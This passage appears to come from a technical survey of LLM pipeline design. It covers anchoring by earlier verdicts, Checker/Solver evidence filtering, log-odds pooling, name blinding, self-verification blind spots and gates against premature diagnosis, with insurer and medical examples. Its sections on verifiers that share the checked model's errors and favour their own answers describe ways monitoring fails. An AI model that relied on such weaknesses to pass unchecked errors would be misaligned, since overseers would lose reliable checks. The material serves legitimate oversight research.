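An early conclusion can affect which evidence a system accepts, even when the system splits its work into separate calls. If the insurer used a second call to check whether the plumber's report was reliable, and included the draft recommendation "pay" in the prompt, the model might rate the report by how well it fitted that recommendation. The simplest way to prevent this is to leave the recommendation out of the prompt.

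### What an earlier verdict does to a judge

In an experiment separate from their tests of instructions, Kapetanovic and colleagues measured how much a visible verdict affects scoring. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the other, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. Without telling the models, the researchers drew that score at random from the range below 4, the level needed for acceptance, so it carried no information about the text.

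Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the earlier score. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of texts that reached 4 fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. On one creative-writing task, the probability that GPT-4.1 would give a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, and it made hardly any difference whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9. The attempt number may have contributed to these effects, since the researchers never showed the score without it.

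Showing a model an earlier verdict can also make it less likely to correct a mistake. An earlier classifier had mislabelled 222 business messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them when it saw only the message, but 25 when it also saw the wrong label. Since warnings and step-by-step instructions didn't help reliably, Kapetanovic and colleagues regard removing the earlier verdict as the direct safeguard. The drawback is that the second check can't benefit from anything useful the earlier reviewer knew.

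### When more evidence makes a model worse

Zhang and colleagues apply the safeguard to evidence from software tools. In their clearest test, a model had to screen 400 photographs of the back of the eye for glaucoma. Three image tools each traced the optic disc and the cup, a hollow at its centre, and calculated the ratio of the cup's height to the disc's. A high ratio is a sign of glaucoma. A tool that traces the wrong outline still returns a precise-looking ratio, with nothing to indicate the error.

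Of the 400 cases the model got right without seeing any results, it got 178 wrong when it saw all three. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence hijacking. Accuracy was 83% when all three results were correct, 61% when one was wrong and below 50% when more were wrong. Too much text was not the cause, because every case came with three results.

In theory, extra evidence should never hurt, because a reader can ignore it. Here it should not help either, because the tools calculated their ratios from the photograph. But models are imperfect readers, so what matters is how much information they can use. For a set of tool results A, Zhang and colleagues define this usable information as

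v_x(A) = log q(y | x, A) − log q(y | x),

where x is the photograph, y is the correct answer and q is the probability the model gives it. If a correct ratio raises that probability from 50% to 80%, its usable information is log 1.6, or 0.47. If a wrong ratio lowers it from 50% to 20%, the value is log 0.4, or −0.92.

The theory rules out negative values on average only for a reader that can disregard what it has been given, an ability called "optional ignorance". A language model lacks this ability because it computes each new token from everything in its context. Instructing it to ignore a wrong ratio adds text to the context but leaves the ratio there. Software outside the model can restore the option of ignoring the ratio by keeping it out of the context.

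### Admitting evidence card by card

The system works in three steps:

1. Each tool's result goes on a card, which states the finding and shows the material behind it, such as the traced outline drawn over the photograph or a passage quoted word for word.
2. A call named the Checker reads the original input and all the cards. It judges whether the material on each card supports the finding and whether the cards contradict one another, then admits or rejects each card. Contradictions show it where to look, but its decision rests on the original input, since several tools can make the same mistake.
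3. A call named the Solver reads the original input and the admitted cards. It answers eight times, and the majority decides.

The Checker and the Solver are both Qwen3-VL-8B with no extra training, but the Checker receives nothing from the Solver. In the insurer's system, a card might contain "cause: slow leak" and the quoted sentence about months of dripping. The Checker would compare the card with the plumber's report without seeing the draft that recommended payment.

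Zhang and colleagues kept the Solver and the pool of cards the same and changed only which cards the Solver saw. For the two imaging tasks, the table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on ill and on healthy patients, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Cards shown to the Solver | Glaucoma | Pneumonia on chest X-rays | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.676 | 65.0% |
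| All | 0.627 | 0.821 | 72.3% |
| Random cards, as many as the Checker admitted | 0.637 | 0.803 | 71.8% |
| Only those the Checker rejected | 0.659 | 0.579 | 69.7% |
| Only those the Checker admitted | 0.730 | 0.837 | 72.9% |

Despite the 178 new errors, showing all the glaucoma cards barely changed balanced accuracy, so the cards must also have corrected some wrong answers. Balanced accuracy weights both groups of patients equally, so a few corrections in the smaller group can offset many errors in the larger one.

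### Choosing better evidence or just showing less

A filter might help only because it gives the Solver less to read. The random-card condition controls for this by showing the Solver as many random cards in each case as the Checker had admitted, so any remaining difference must come from which cards the Checker chose. On glaucoma, showing fewer cards at random gained 0.010 over showing them all, and showing the Checker's cards instead gained another 0.093.

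On the exam questions, the cards quoted passages from medical texts, and most passages were useful. Showing fewer passages, picked at random, lowered the score by 0.5 points. Choosing them well instead of at random raised it by 1.0, for a net gain of about half a point. Nearly all of the system's advantage over answering without cards on these questions came from finding the passages rather than checking them.

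Zhang and colleagues also predict how much a filter will gain by choosing well. Suppose three cards have usable information of +0.4, +0.1 and −0.8, and their effects simply add up. A filter that admits the first two gets +0.5. Two cards picked at random would give −0.2 on average, so the choice is worth 0.7. For K cards, the general formula is

gain from choosing ≈ average of K · Cov(a_c, v_x(c)),

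where a_c is 1 if the filter admits card c and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance is positive when the filter tends to admit the more helpful cards. Across 483 variations of the glaucoma filter, the predicted and measured gains had a rank correlation of 0.86. The formula requires the correct answers, so it is a way to test a filter on old cases rather than to run one on new cases.

The Checker still made mistakes. It admitted 87% of the accurate tracings and 19% of the inaccurate ones in eyes with glaucoma, and 76% and 22% in healthy eyes. Without the original photograph, it admitted more of the inaccurate tracings, 27% in eyes with glaucoma and 31% in healthy eyes. This is a good reason to give the insurer's Checker the plumber's whole report as well as the card that quotes from it.

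Judging the evidence within the answering call worked less well. An agent that called the tools, read their results and answered in one context scored 0.544 on glaucoma, worse than with no tools. That comparison overstates the separate Checker's benefit, because the agent followed its usual procedure, which has no eight-answer vote. When the Solver called the tools itself and kept the vote, it scored 0.606. On the chest X-rays, the same arrangement scored 0.814, not significantly worse than the 0.837 with a Checker. A separate check is therefore most useful when the tools are often wrong.

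None of these comparisons tests a separate Checker that can see a draft answer. The gain on glaucoma could come mostly from having a dedicated step that compares each card with the photograph, with little added by hiding the answer. The experiments with earlier scores make it plausible that a visible draft would bias the Checker, but they used other models and tasks.

The system used about 25,000 tokens per glaucoma case, compared with 37,000 to 165,000 for three systems in which several agents discuss the evidence. A single answer without tools or voting would use far fewer tokens than any of these systems.

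### Arithmetic in place of a final judgement

The Solver still has to weigh the admitted cards, and it can settle on an answer early while doing so. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) uses a fixed formula for the weighing instead. A model reads each source separately and returns the hypothesis that the source supports, a reliability class, a reason, and a record of where the evidence came from. The reliability class depends on observable facts, such as whether the source is long enough to be informative and whether the model gave a grounded reason. Wu does not use the model's stated confidence, because models are poor at estimating it.

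The program then gives each source a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a source of that class says such a thing when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Multiplying the ratios together with the prior odds gives the final odds. Programs usually add logarithms instead, which comes to the same thing:

log-odds(y) = prior log-odds(y) + ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n,

where ℓ_i is the logarithm of the ratio for source i.

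Suppose the insurer's hypothesis is that the leak was gradual, and gradual and sudden leaks are equally common in its past claims. The builder's estimate happens to include the replacement of rotten joists. With invented ratios, the calculation is:

| Item | Odds | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Even | 0 |
| Plumber's report | 4 to 1 for | +1.39 |
| Builder's estimate | 4 to 1 for | +1.39 |
| Claim form | 1.5 to 1 against | −0.41 |
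| Total | 10.7 to 1 for | +2.37 |

Odds of 10.7 to 1 are a probability of 10.7 / 11.7, or about 0.91. The result is the same whichever document the program adds first. If the call that reads the claim form misjudges the evidence because of the story of the burst pipe, the error is limited to that one row.

The sum treats the sources as independent once the truth is known. If the builder learned about the leak from the plumber, the two documents partly repeat each other. For a group of m related sources with correlation ρ, Wu multiplies their combined contribution by

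κ = 1 / (1 + ρ(m − 1)).

With a correlation of 0.5, the plumber and the builder together contribute 2.77 / 1.5 = 1.85 instead of 2.77, and the probability falls from 0.91 to 0.81. Wu presents this adjustment as a rule of thumb that is exact only when the sources are fully independent or fully redundant.

### Why counting votes drifts

Many systems count votes instead. The insurer might conclude that the leak was gradual whenever two sources say so. Wu shows that this rule's standard of proof falls as the number of sources rises.

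Suppose each source reports the hypothesis 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and the prior probability is 20%. Each "yes" then adds log(0.9 / 0.2) = 1.50 to the log-odds. Each source that was asked and did not say "yes" adds log(0.1 / 0.8) = −2.08. With exactly two "yes" votes, the probability is:

| Sources consulted | "Yes" votes | Probability that the hypothesis is true |
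|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.001 |

The voting rule accepts the hypothesis in every row. Wu calls this count-scale drift. It gets worse as sources become more reliable, because a reliable source's silence is stronger evidence against the hypothesis. A threshold on the pooled probability avoids the problem.

The drift occurs only when an omission counts as an answer. If the estimate only lists prices, its failure to mention the leak isn't evidence either way, and the insurer should leave it out of the sum. A document that the system never retrieved should not count as a "no" either.

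Giving better sources more votes solves the problem only if each class of source has a weight proportional to the gap between what a "yes" and a "no" from that class add to the log-odds. In one of Wu's examples, three classes have gaps of 0.82, 2.20 and 5.89, but a developer has given them weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0. Although these weights never put a worse class above a better one, the rule can still accept one case and reject another with stronger evidence.

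Wu derived the pooling formula but did not test it. The experiments used a system that explains why business deals ended as they did, based on recorded conversations. It combines evidence by a weighted vote with weights set by hand. Wu kept that vote the same and compared ways of reading the sources. When the model read each source separately, 82% of the reasons it gave were correct, compared with 65% when it read them all in one prompt. But it found 46% of the correct reasons, compared with 61% for the single prompt. A version that filled gaps with the most common reason tied with the single prompt on a score that combines both measures. These results come from 33 cases, too few to rank the methods.

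Wu's readers were also only partly isolated, because each received the two previous sources and summaries of older ones along with its own source. A misreading could therefore pass from one call to the next. The insurer's documents can mostly be understood on their own, so its readers could do without that context.

### Hiding names that trigger prior beliefs

A call that cannot see the draft answer may still be influenced by what the model learned in training about a name in the evidence. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) describes a way to detect this, developed for a system that ranks genes as targets for cancer drugs. A program shuffles the rows and replaces each gene's name with the same code throughout, so the model can still connect data about the same gene. One fresh session ranks the coded genes, another ranks the same genes under their real names, and the program compares the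 two lists.

Claude ranked the gene KRAS first for colorectal cancer when given its name and fifth when the gene was labeled "Gene_088". With the name visible, it cited "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", which was not in the data. Across four cancers, hiding the names changed an average of 16% of the top 20 genes, but both rankings included the same approved drug targets. When Claude ranked S&P 500 companies as investments, hiding the names changed about 7 of the top 20.

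Some of these changes may be variation between runs, since Cuccarese ran each cancer comparison only once. The stock rankings are better evidence of a real bias. Over five runs with different random codes and row orders, two companies ranked higher in four of the runs when the model saw their names.

Cuccarese does not claim that the blinded rankings are better. Drugs that target KRAS exist, and someone choosing a target may want the model to take them into account. The comparison shows how much the result depends on knowledge from outside the data, but it can understate that dependence because other details may reveal the name. For example, a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer practically identifies KRAS.

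The insurer could replace the homeowner's name, the street and the plumbing firm with codes, and run the claim with and without the codes. If the recommendation repeatedly changed when the names were restored, the model would probably be using information that was not in the file. The insurer would then have to decide whether something like a firm's reputation was a legitimate reason to doubt its report.

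### What a supervisor can check

The insurer can check the log to see whether the Checker received the draft, an earlier score or a name, but the draft can also influence the Checker indirectly. If the call that writes the cards receives the draft, it can select quotations that support it, and the Checker can reject cards but cannot add missing ones. The insurer should therefore hide the draft from both calls. This does not work for every kind of check, because a call that reviews a proposed diagnosis, for example, has to see the diagnosis.

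The log also records which cards the Checker rejected. A supervisor can put a rejected card back and run the Solver again to see whether the rejection changed the answer. The insurer could also run the random-card control on past claims with known outcomes, to test whether its Checker does better than a random choice of the same number of cards.

Wu's formula leaves the fullest record, because the supervisor can recalculate the result without a model. Someone who thinks the builder's estimate should have odds of only 2 to 1 can change that row and get a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.91. A Solver leaves no record of how much weight it gave each card. But Wu's record does not show whether the model read the plumber's report correctly.

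### Errors that separate calls share

Hiding the draft prevents the Checker from copying it, but a Checker that runs on the same model may make the same mistake independently. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that Zhang and colleagues used as both Checker and Solver, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 3.2 times higher when the answer was its own.

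They then hid the wrong answer and had the same model solve the problem again. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a follow-up analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt was correct only 8% of the time. Accepting an answer whenever a blind second attempt agreed with it let through more errors than asking the model directly whether the answer was right.

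The Checker in the glaucoma system has an easier task, because it looks for errors made by tools rather than by itself. But if the model is wrong about what a glaucomatous eye looks like, the Checker and the Solver will probably make the same mistake. If the insurer's model treats any pipe that finally bursts as a "sudden" event, every call that applies the policy may repeat that error, with or without a draft in its context.

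*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls the resulting limit a blind-spot ceiling. Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 claims correctly, and its checks can never detect 5 of the 20 errors. Even if further checks by the same model catch the other 15 and reject no correct answers, 5 of the 85 accepted answers will be wrong. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing mathematical proofs, reports this kind of failure. Its developers first used separate calls to one model to write and verify proofs. The verifier could not see the writer's reasoning but still often missed subtle flaws.

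Jin and colleagues got better results by giving the blind call a narrower question. In their method, MirageCheck, the model solves the problem again without the original answer. A second call, without the image, turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question. A third call gets only the image and that question, and records what the image shows. A last call decides which answer this observation supports, without being told which came first. For the insurer, the neutral question might be what the plumber found at the joint, and the call that answers it would not be told that the alternatives were "sudden" and "gradual".

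MirageCheck accepted 40% or 45% of wrong answers, depending on whether one averages the results by dataset or by model. The best earlier method accepted about 59%. MirageCheck's balanced accuracy was only about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. It took about nine calls per case.

Averaging more answers from the same model helps very little when its errors are shared. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions that called for rough numerical estimates. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. The number of independent answers that N correlated ones are worth is

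N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

so 30 answers from one model were worth about 1.1. Wu's discount for related sources has the same form. Calls that read different documents should be less correlated than calls that answer the same question, but the insurer would have to measure by how much before relying on the sum.

Using a different model for the check should help, though models from different developers also share errors. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation between answers from different models was 0.591, so 30 answers provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option more often than chance, especially if both models are accurate.

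*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the two remedies on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Judging by the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written the pieces. Moving its review to a fresh session did not significantly change a score combining errors found and false alarms, which was 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the session that had produced the work. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer rather than from its being a different model.

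## A gate that holds back a diagnosis until the evidence suffices

Checking the evidence does not help if the model submits its diagnosis before gathering enough of it, a mistake doctors call premature closure. A gate can prevent this by rejecting a diagnosis that comes too soon, but it needs a way to determine when the evidence is sufficient.

### What a cautious prompt achieves

Developers usually try telling the model to be careful first, because that takes almost no effort. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five models questions from two medical exams with the correct option removed, and let the models abstain. They also used 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with doctor-written grading criteria, and 191 queries that doctors had designed to provoke unsafe advice. They ran every test with an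 ordinary prompt and with a safety prompt, which told the model to abstain, ask for details, refuse or recommend urgent care where appropriate. The table gives the average share of premature answers across the five models.

| Test | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, correct option removed | 71% | 47% |
| AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | 70% | 48% |
| HealthBench | 30% | 23% |
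| Queries designed to provoke unsafe advice | 78% | 65% |

The safety prompt reduced premature answers in every model and every test, but many remained. Four of the models lost only about 1 point of accuracy on intact exam questions. Grok 3 improved most on MedQA, where its rate of premature answers fell from 75% to 29%, but its accuracy on intact questions dropped noticeably.

The models detected danger much more reliably than missing information. Among HealthBench questions that lacked important details, models given the ordinary prompt answered too soon on 81% of those that sounded harmless and 19% of those that sounded urgent.

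In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can wait for enough information before making a diagnosis, whereas an exam question with no correct option tests only whether a model can decline to answer. They divided 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital into as many as five parts each, such as symptoms, history and the psychiatrist's examination, and showed nine models one part at a time. Two psychiatrists had marked the earliest part at which there was enough information for a diagnosis.

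When the prompt asked for a diagnosis at each stage, most diagnoses came too early, partly because the models were following that instruction. A second prompt told the models to diagnose only when the evidence was sufficient and otherwise to request what was missing. Premature diagnoses became much rarer and more diagnoses came on time, but in many cases the models never made a diagnosis.

The same trade-off appeared when the models were given the whole note and could abstain. Gemma-3-27B diagnosed more than 90% of the cases that the psychiatrists considered insufficient. Mistral-3.1-24B diagnosed fewer of those cases, but abstained on nearly 60% of the cases with enough information. Only about 9% of the notes were insufficient, so it is hard to measure precisely how often the models wrongly diagnosed them. Still, the prompt seems to have made the models more reluctant to diagnose in general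 rather than better at recognising when to abstain.

### Withholding the question

A developer can also delay the answer by delaying the question. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, split 1,035 exam cases into parts and compared two orders. In one, the model saw the question and its options at the start, with an instruction to wait until it had enough information. It could change its answer later. In the other, it saw the question only after all the evidence. These are results for three models on the MedQA cases:

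| Model | Question first: initial answer | Question first: final answer | Question last | Everything in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |

GPT-5-mini's final score barely fell when it answered early, as long as it could revise. For such a model, a gate matters mainly when the first answer is final, as it is when the insurer sends a payment. When Med42-70B, a model specialised for medicine, saw the question first, it almost always answered before seeing any evidence, and its final score was almost 11 points lower. This suggests that its early answers influenced its later ones.

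Striking evidence made the models more likely to answer. Fang and colleagues moved the laboratory results to different turns in ten-turn cases. When the results came at the second turn, GPT-5-mini answered immediately 75% of the time, despite the instruction to wait. It did so 14% of the time when they came in the middle and 8% when they came at the end, partly because it had often answered already.

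The insurer knows that a claim needs four documents, so it can easily withhold the question "Should we pay?" until the model has read all four, although the model will probably infer the question from the claim form. In a medical consultation, the doctor doesn't start with a complete file and has to decide what to ask.

### Questions that follow the first diagnosis

When a model chooses its own questions, an early leaning toward one diagnosis can influence which evidence it collects. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), models interviewed simulated patients who could have several conditions at once. In one experiment, each of 195 patients had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 interviewed each patient twice, once with an opening complaint from each condition. It named the condition behind the opening complaint in 65% of interviews and the other condition in 32%. The prompt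 included an explicit instruction not to stop investigating after finding one likely diagnosis.

To test whether the questions contributed, Kesmen and colleagues had a fresh call to each of four open-weight models read the transcript after each turn and list the diagnoses that the evidence supported. Before any questions, the fresh call listed the opening condition 8 percentage points more often than an equally severe second condition. By the time the interviewing model stopped, the gap had grown to 16 points. The fresh call was not given the interviewing model's diagnosis, so Kesmen and colleagues conclude that the evidence itself had shifted toward the opening condition. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the questions in the transcript might have revealed which diagnosis the interviewing model favored.

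A comparison with a decision tree, a simple program that picks each question based on the previous answers, gives stronger evidence that the questions were poor. For patients with two respiratory conditions, GPT-5.6 nearly always asked all 20 questions allowed, while the tree asked about eight. A statistical classifier then correctly identified both conditions for 46% of patients using the answers to GPT-5.6's questions, and for 73% using the answers to the tree's. The researchers had trained the tree and the classifier on patients from the same generator, which gave them an advantage over GPT-5.6.

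GPT-5.6 normally stopped after about seven questions in the main interviews. When Kesmen and colleagues made it continue to 20, it added mostly wrong diagnoses, and its list matched the patient's true conditions no better. A gate that only delays the answer may therefore achieve little if the model chooses what evidence to collect in the meantime. The insurer should set the list of required documents itself instead of letting the model request whatever fits its first impression.

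### Marking the point at which the evidence is enough

Researchers can study the timing of a diagnosis alone by fixing the evidence and its order. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,050 cases built from published medical reports. Each case has ten possible diagnoses and an average of 25.6 pieces of evidence, which arrive one at a time. After each piece, the model either waits or submits a diagnosis, which ends the case.

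They define the sufficiency boundary as

t* = min{t : C(t) = {y*}},

where C(t) is the set of diagnoses still compatible with the first t pieces of evidence, and y* is the correct one. The boundary is therefore the first turn at which only the correct diagnosis remains. On average, it falls at turn 21.3.

In one case, a 56-year-old man had been losing his hearing in one ear for a year. The first eight pieces of evidence included hearing tests, a thickened eardrum and a clay-like substance that surgeons found behind it. The ninth was a microscope image of branching fungal threads, which identified a ball of fungus in the middle ear, so the boundary is turn 9.

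Let s_t be 1 if the evidence is sufficient at turn t and 0 if it is not, and let c_t be 1 if the model submits a diagnosis at that turn and 0 if it waits. The two timing errors are

premature_t = c_t · (1 − s_t)

delayed_t = (1 − c_t) · s_t.

A model that submits at turn 7 makes a premature error, since c is 1 and s is 0, even if it correctly guesses the fungus. A model that waits at turn 9 makes a delayed error, and another at every later turn until it submits. A wrong diagnosis after the boundary is a diagnostic error but not a timing error.

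The prompt stated the rule clearly. It told the models to wait while more than one diagnosis remained possible and to answer as soon as the evidence excluded all but one. Feng and colleagues tested nine models without a reasoning channel and seven of them with one:

| Model | Submitted early | At the boundary | Late | Never | Submitted early with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
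| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 37% | 10% | 18% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37% | 46% | 9% | 9% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25% | 27% | 11% | 37% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17% | 44% | 8% | 31% | Not tested |

More capable models generally submitted early less often, but several of them often failed to submit at all. Even a small chance of submitting at each turn makes early submission likely over a long case. If a model had a 5% chance of submitting at each of the 20 turns before the boundary, it would submit early in 64% of cases (1 − 0.95²⁰).

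With reasoning, the share of submissions that came early rose in all seven models, to between 94.1% and 99.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. The timing result did not depend on the exact boundary, since at least 85% of submissions were still early when Feng and colleagues allowed a margin of two turns. They do not establish why reasoning had this effect. Reasoning about incomplete evidence may give the model an argument for whichever diagnosis currently looks best, which it then acts on. The models wrote their reasoning before each decision, as a reasoning channel is supposed to ensure, but still decided before most of the evidence had arrived.

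### Blocking early submissions

Feng and colleagues then tested a gate they call Natural Gate on every case that a model had answered early. They restarted each case and turned any attempt to submit before the boundary into a decision to wait. They also kept each blocked diagnosis out of the conversation so the model could not read it. At the boundary, they removed the gate without telling the model, which could then submit or keep waiting.

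| Model | Cases answered early | Accuracy on them without the gate | Accuracy on them with the gate | Gain over all 1,050 cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 55.6% | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 371 | 32.6% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1% | 82.8% | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 258 | 37.2% | 69.4% | 7.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 178 | 45.5% | 77.0% | 5.3 |

Across all nine models, accuracy on the cases originally answered early rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points. The gate turned a correct diagnosis into a failure in only 2% to 6% of these cases. The models therefore often had the knowledge to make the right diagnosis but stopped before they saw the evidence for it.

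Most of this gain probably comes from the additional evidence, not from a better way of weighing it. A model that has read 21 findings should do better than one that has read five. The experiment measures how much worse the models do when they stop early, but it does not show that they weighed the later findings without bias.

No deployed system has the annotated boundary that this gate relies on. A cruder gate could hold every answer until the last piece of evidence arrives. In these cases, the last piece arrives only about four turns after the average boundary, but a hospital can nearly always order another test, so it has no clear last piece to wait for.

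### A gate that runs without the annotation

Feng and colleagues also built a system that judges sufficiency for itself, called EVD-Harness. Before it sees any patients, a language model compiles a reference collection from other case reports. Its most important pages describe diseases that are easy to confuse, what they have in common and which finding tells them apart. For each new piece of evidence, the system then works as follows:

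1. The program adds the evidence to a complete record of the case. It retrieves relevant reference pages and asks the model which of the possible diagnoses the evidence now separates.
2. The model reads the record, the reference pages and the list of diagnoses, and either proposes a diagnosis or waits. It can see only the last two actions, so that a long series of waits does not encourage it to go on waiting.
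3. If it proposes a diagnosis, a separate call to the same model acts as a witness. The witness explains which findings favour that diagnosis over the others and whether anything missing could change the choice. It then accepts the diagnosis or asks to wait, and copies passages from the record as citations.
4. Ordinary code checks that each citation matches the record word for word. If the witness accepted the diagnosis but a citation fails the check, the model gets one chance to correct it.
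5. A controller submits the diagnosis or tells the system to wait for more evidence.

The controller's rule is

V_t = S_t · 1[∅ ≠ Q_t ⊆ P_t].

S_t is 1 if the witness accepts the diagnosis, explains what distinguishes it and finds no important gap. Q_t is the set of citations, and P_t is the set of passages in the record so far. The last factor is 1 if there is at least one citation and all of them are genuine. The controller submits the diagnosis at the first turn where V_t is 1. If that never happens, the case ends without an answer.

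Code guarantees only the last factor. In the insurer's system, a witness could quote the claim form's statement that a pipe burst overnight and accept the diagnosis "sudden burst". The quotation would pass the check even though the plumber's report describes months of dripping. A model still judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and it is shown the proposed diagnosis, unlike a checker that is not given the answer.

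The system improved accuracy by 12.0 to 51.1 points. Unanswered cases count as errors in this table.

| Model | Accuracy | Submitted early | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.2% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 22.3% → 17.8% | 39.3% → 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 36.0% → 14.4% | 16.4% → 6.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 20.4% | 5.3% → 2.9% |
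| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% |

The system also made the results much less sensitive to the order of the evidence. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the evidence before the boundary, the outcome changed in 29% to 45% of cases for the models alone, but in only 1% to 5% with the system. This is probably because many more submissions came at the boundary, by which point both versions of a case contain the same evidence.

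Some of the starting figures are hard to reconcile with those from the earlier experiment. Kimi-K2.6 submitted early in 17% of cases in that experiment and 50% in this one, so when it submits evidently depends on details of the setup.

### Where the gain came from

Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most, mainly because it answered more cases. On its own, it had left 60% of them unanswered. Holding answers back had little to do with the gain, since the model rarely submitted early even without the system, and the system hardly changed that. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also gained mainly by answering more often.

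In a test on 200 cases, about three quarters of Claude's gain came from changes to how the program ran the conversation, before any check on diagnoses was added. Claude's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 46.5% when it could see only its last two actions, and to 75.0% when the program also used the system's response format and record keeping. The complete system, which also includes reference pages and a witness, scored 86.5%. The other four models did slightly worse with the conversation changes alone than with the ordinary procedure, so their gains must have come from the reference pages and the witness.

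Feng and colleagues separated those two parts on the same 200 cases. The table gives the share of cases in which the system submitted early:

| Model | Neither | Witness only | Reference pages only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.5% | 47.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.0% | 63.0% | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 39.5% | 23.0% | 14.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.5% | 46.5% | 27.0% | 20.5% |
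| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.5% | 9.0% | 18.0% | 15.0% |

For every model except Claude, the reference pages reduced early submissions far more than the witness did. With the pages alone, the program submitted every diagnosis the model proposed without delay, so the pages probably helped the model see which alternatives were still possible. The pages also raised accuracy more. Across all five models, adding the witness raised accuracy by 2.5 to 11.0 points without the pages and by 3.5 to 9.0 points with them. Adding the pages to a system that already had the witness raised it by 9.0 to 14.5 points.

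Even irrelevant pages delayed the models' diagnoses. When the four models other than Claude received random pages instead of no pages, their early wrong diagnoses fell by 6.5 to 22.5 points. But accuracy rose by only 1 point, so nearly all of these cases ended in a later wrong diagnosis or no diagnosis. A drop in early errors therefore does not by itself show that a gate works.

A witness can also do harm when no more information will arrive. The questions in DiagnosisArena supply all the information at once, so a refusal only leaves the question unanswered. On this set, the system without the witness beat the complete system for all five models, by 2 to 8 points. For two of the models, a majority vote among six direct answers also beat the complete system. The insurer could therefore switch the witness off once all four documents are in the file, or send the claim to a person if the witness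 still blocks a decision.

### Who decides what is enough

The boundary depends on the list of possible diagnoses. GPT-5.4 proposed nine wrong diagnoses for each case, and Feng and colleagues kept only cases in which the full evidence excluded all nine. A doctor has no such list, and the true diagnosis may be one that nobody has considered. The plumber's report is enough if the insurer asks only whether the leak was sudden or gradual, but it may not be if a leaking washing machine upstairs is also possible.

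Language models also set the boundaries. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 each marked the boundary independently, and Feng and colleagues kept a case only if all three chose the same turn. This and further checks reduced 7,472 usable questions to 1,810, from which the researchers selected the final 1,050. The benchmark therefore favours cases with an unusually clear turning point. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 cases and judged 94% of them accurate. The boundaries these reviewers marked for the same case typically differed by about one turn, and the system kept its advantage when the scoring allowed a margin of one or two turns.

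Claude helped to mark these boundaries, yet it gave no answer in most cases when it had to decide turn by turn. The decisive evidence is evidently easier to find with the whole case in view than to recognise as it arrives. The psychiatrists in Presacan and colleagues' study also had hindsight, because they read each full note before marking where the evidence became sufficient.

### The cost of waiting

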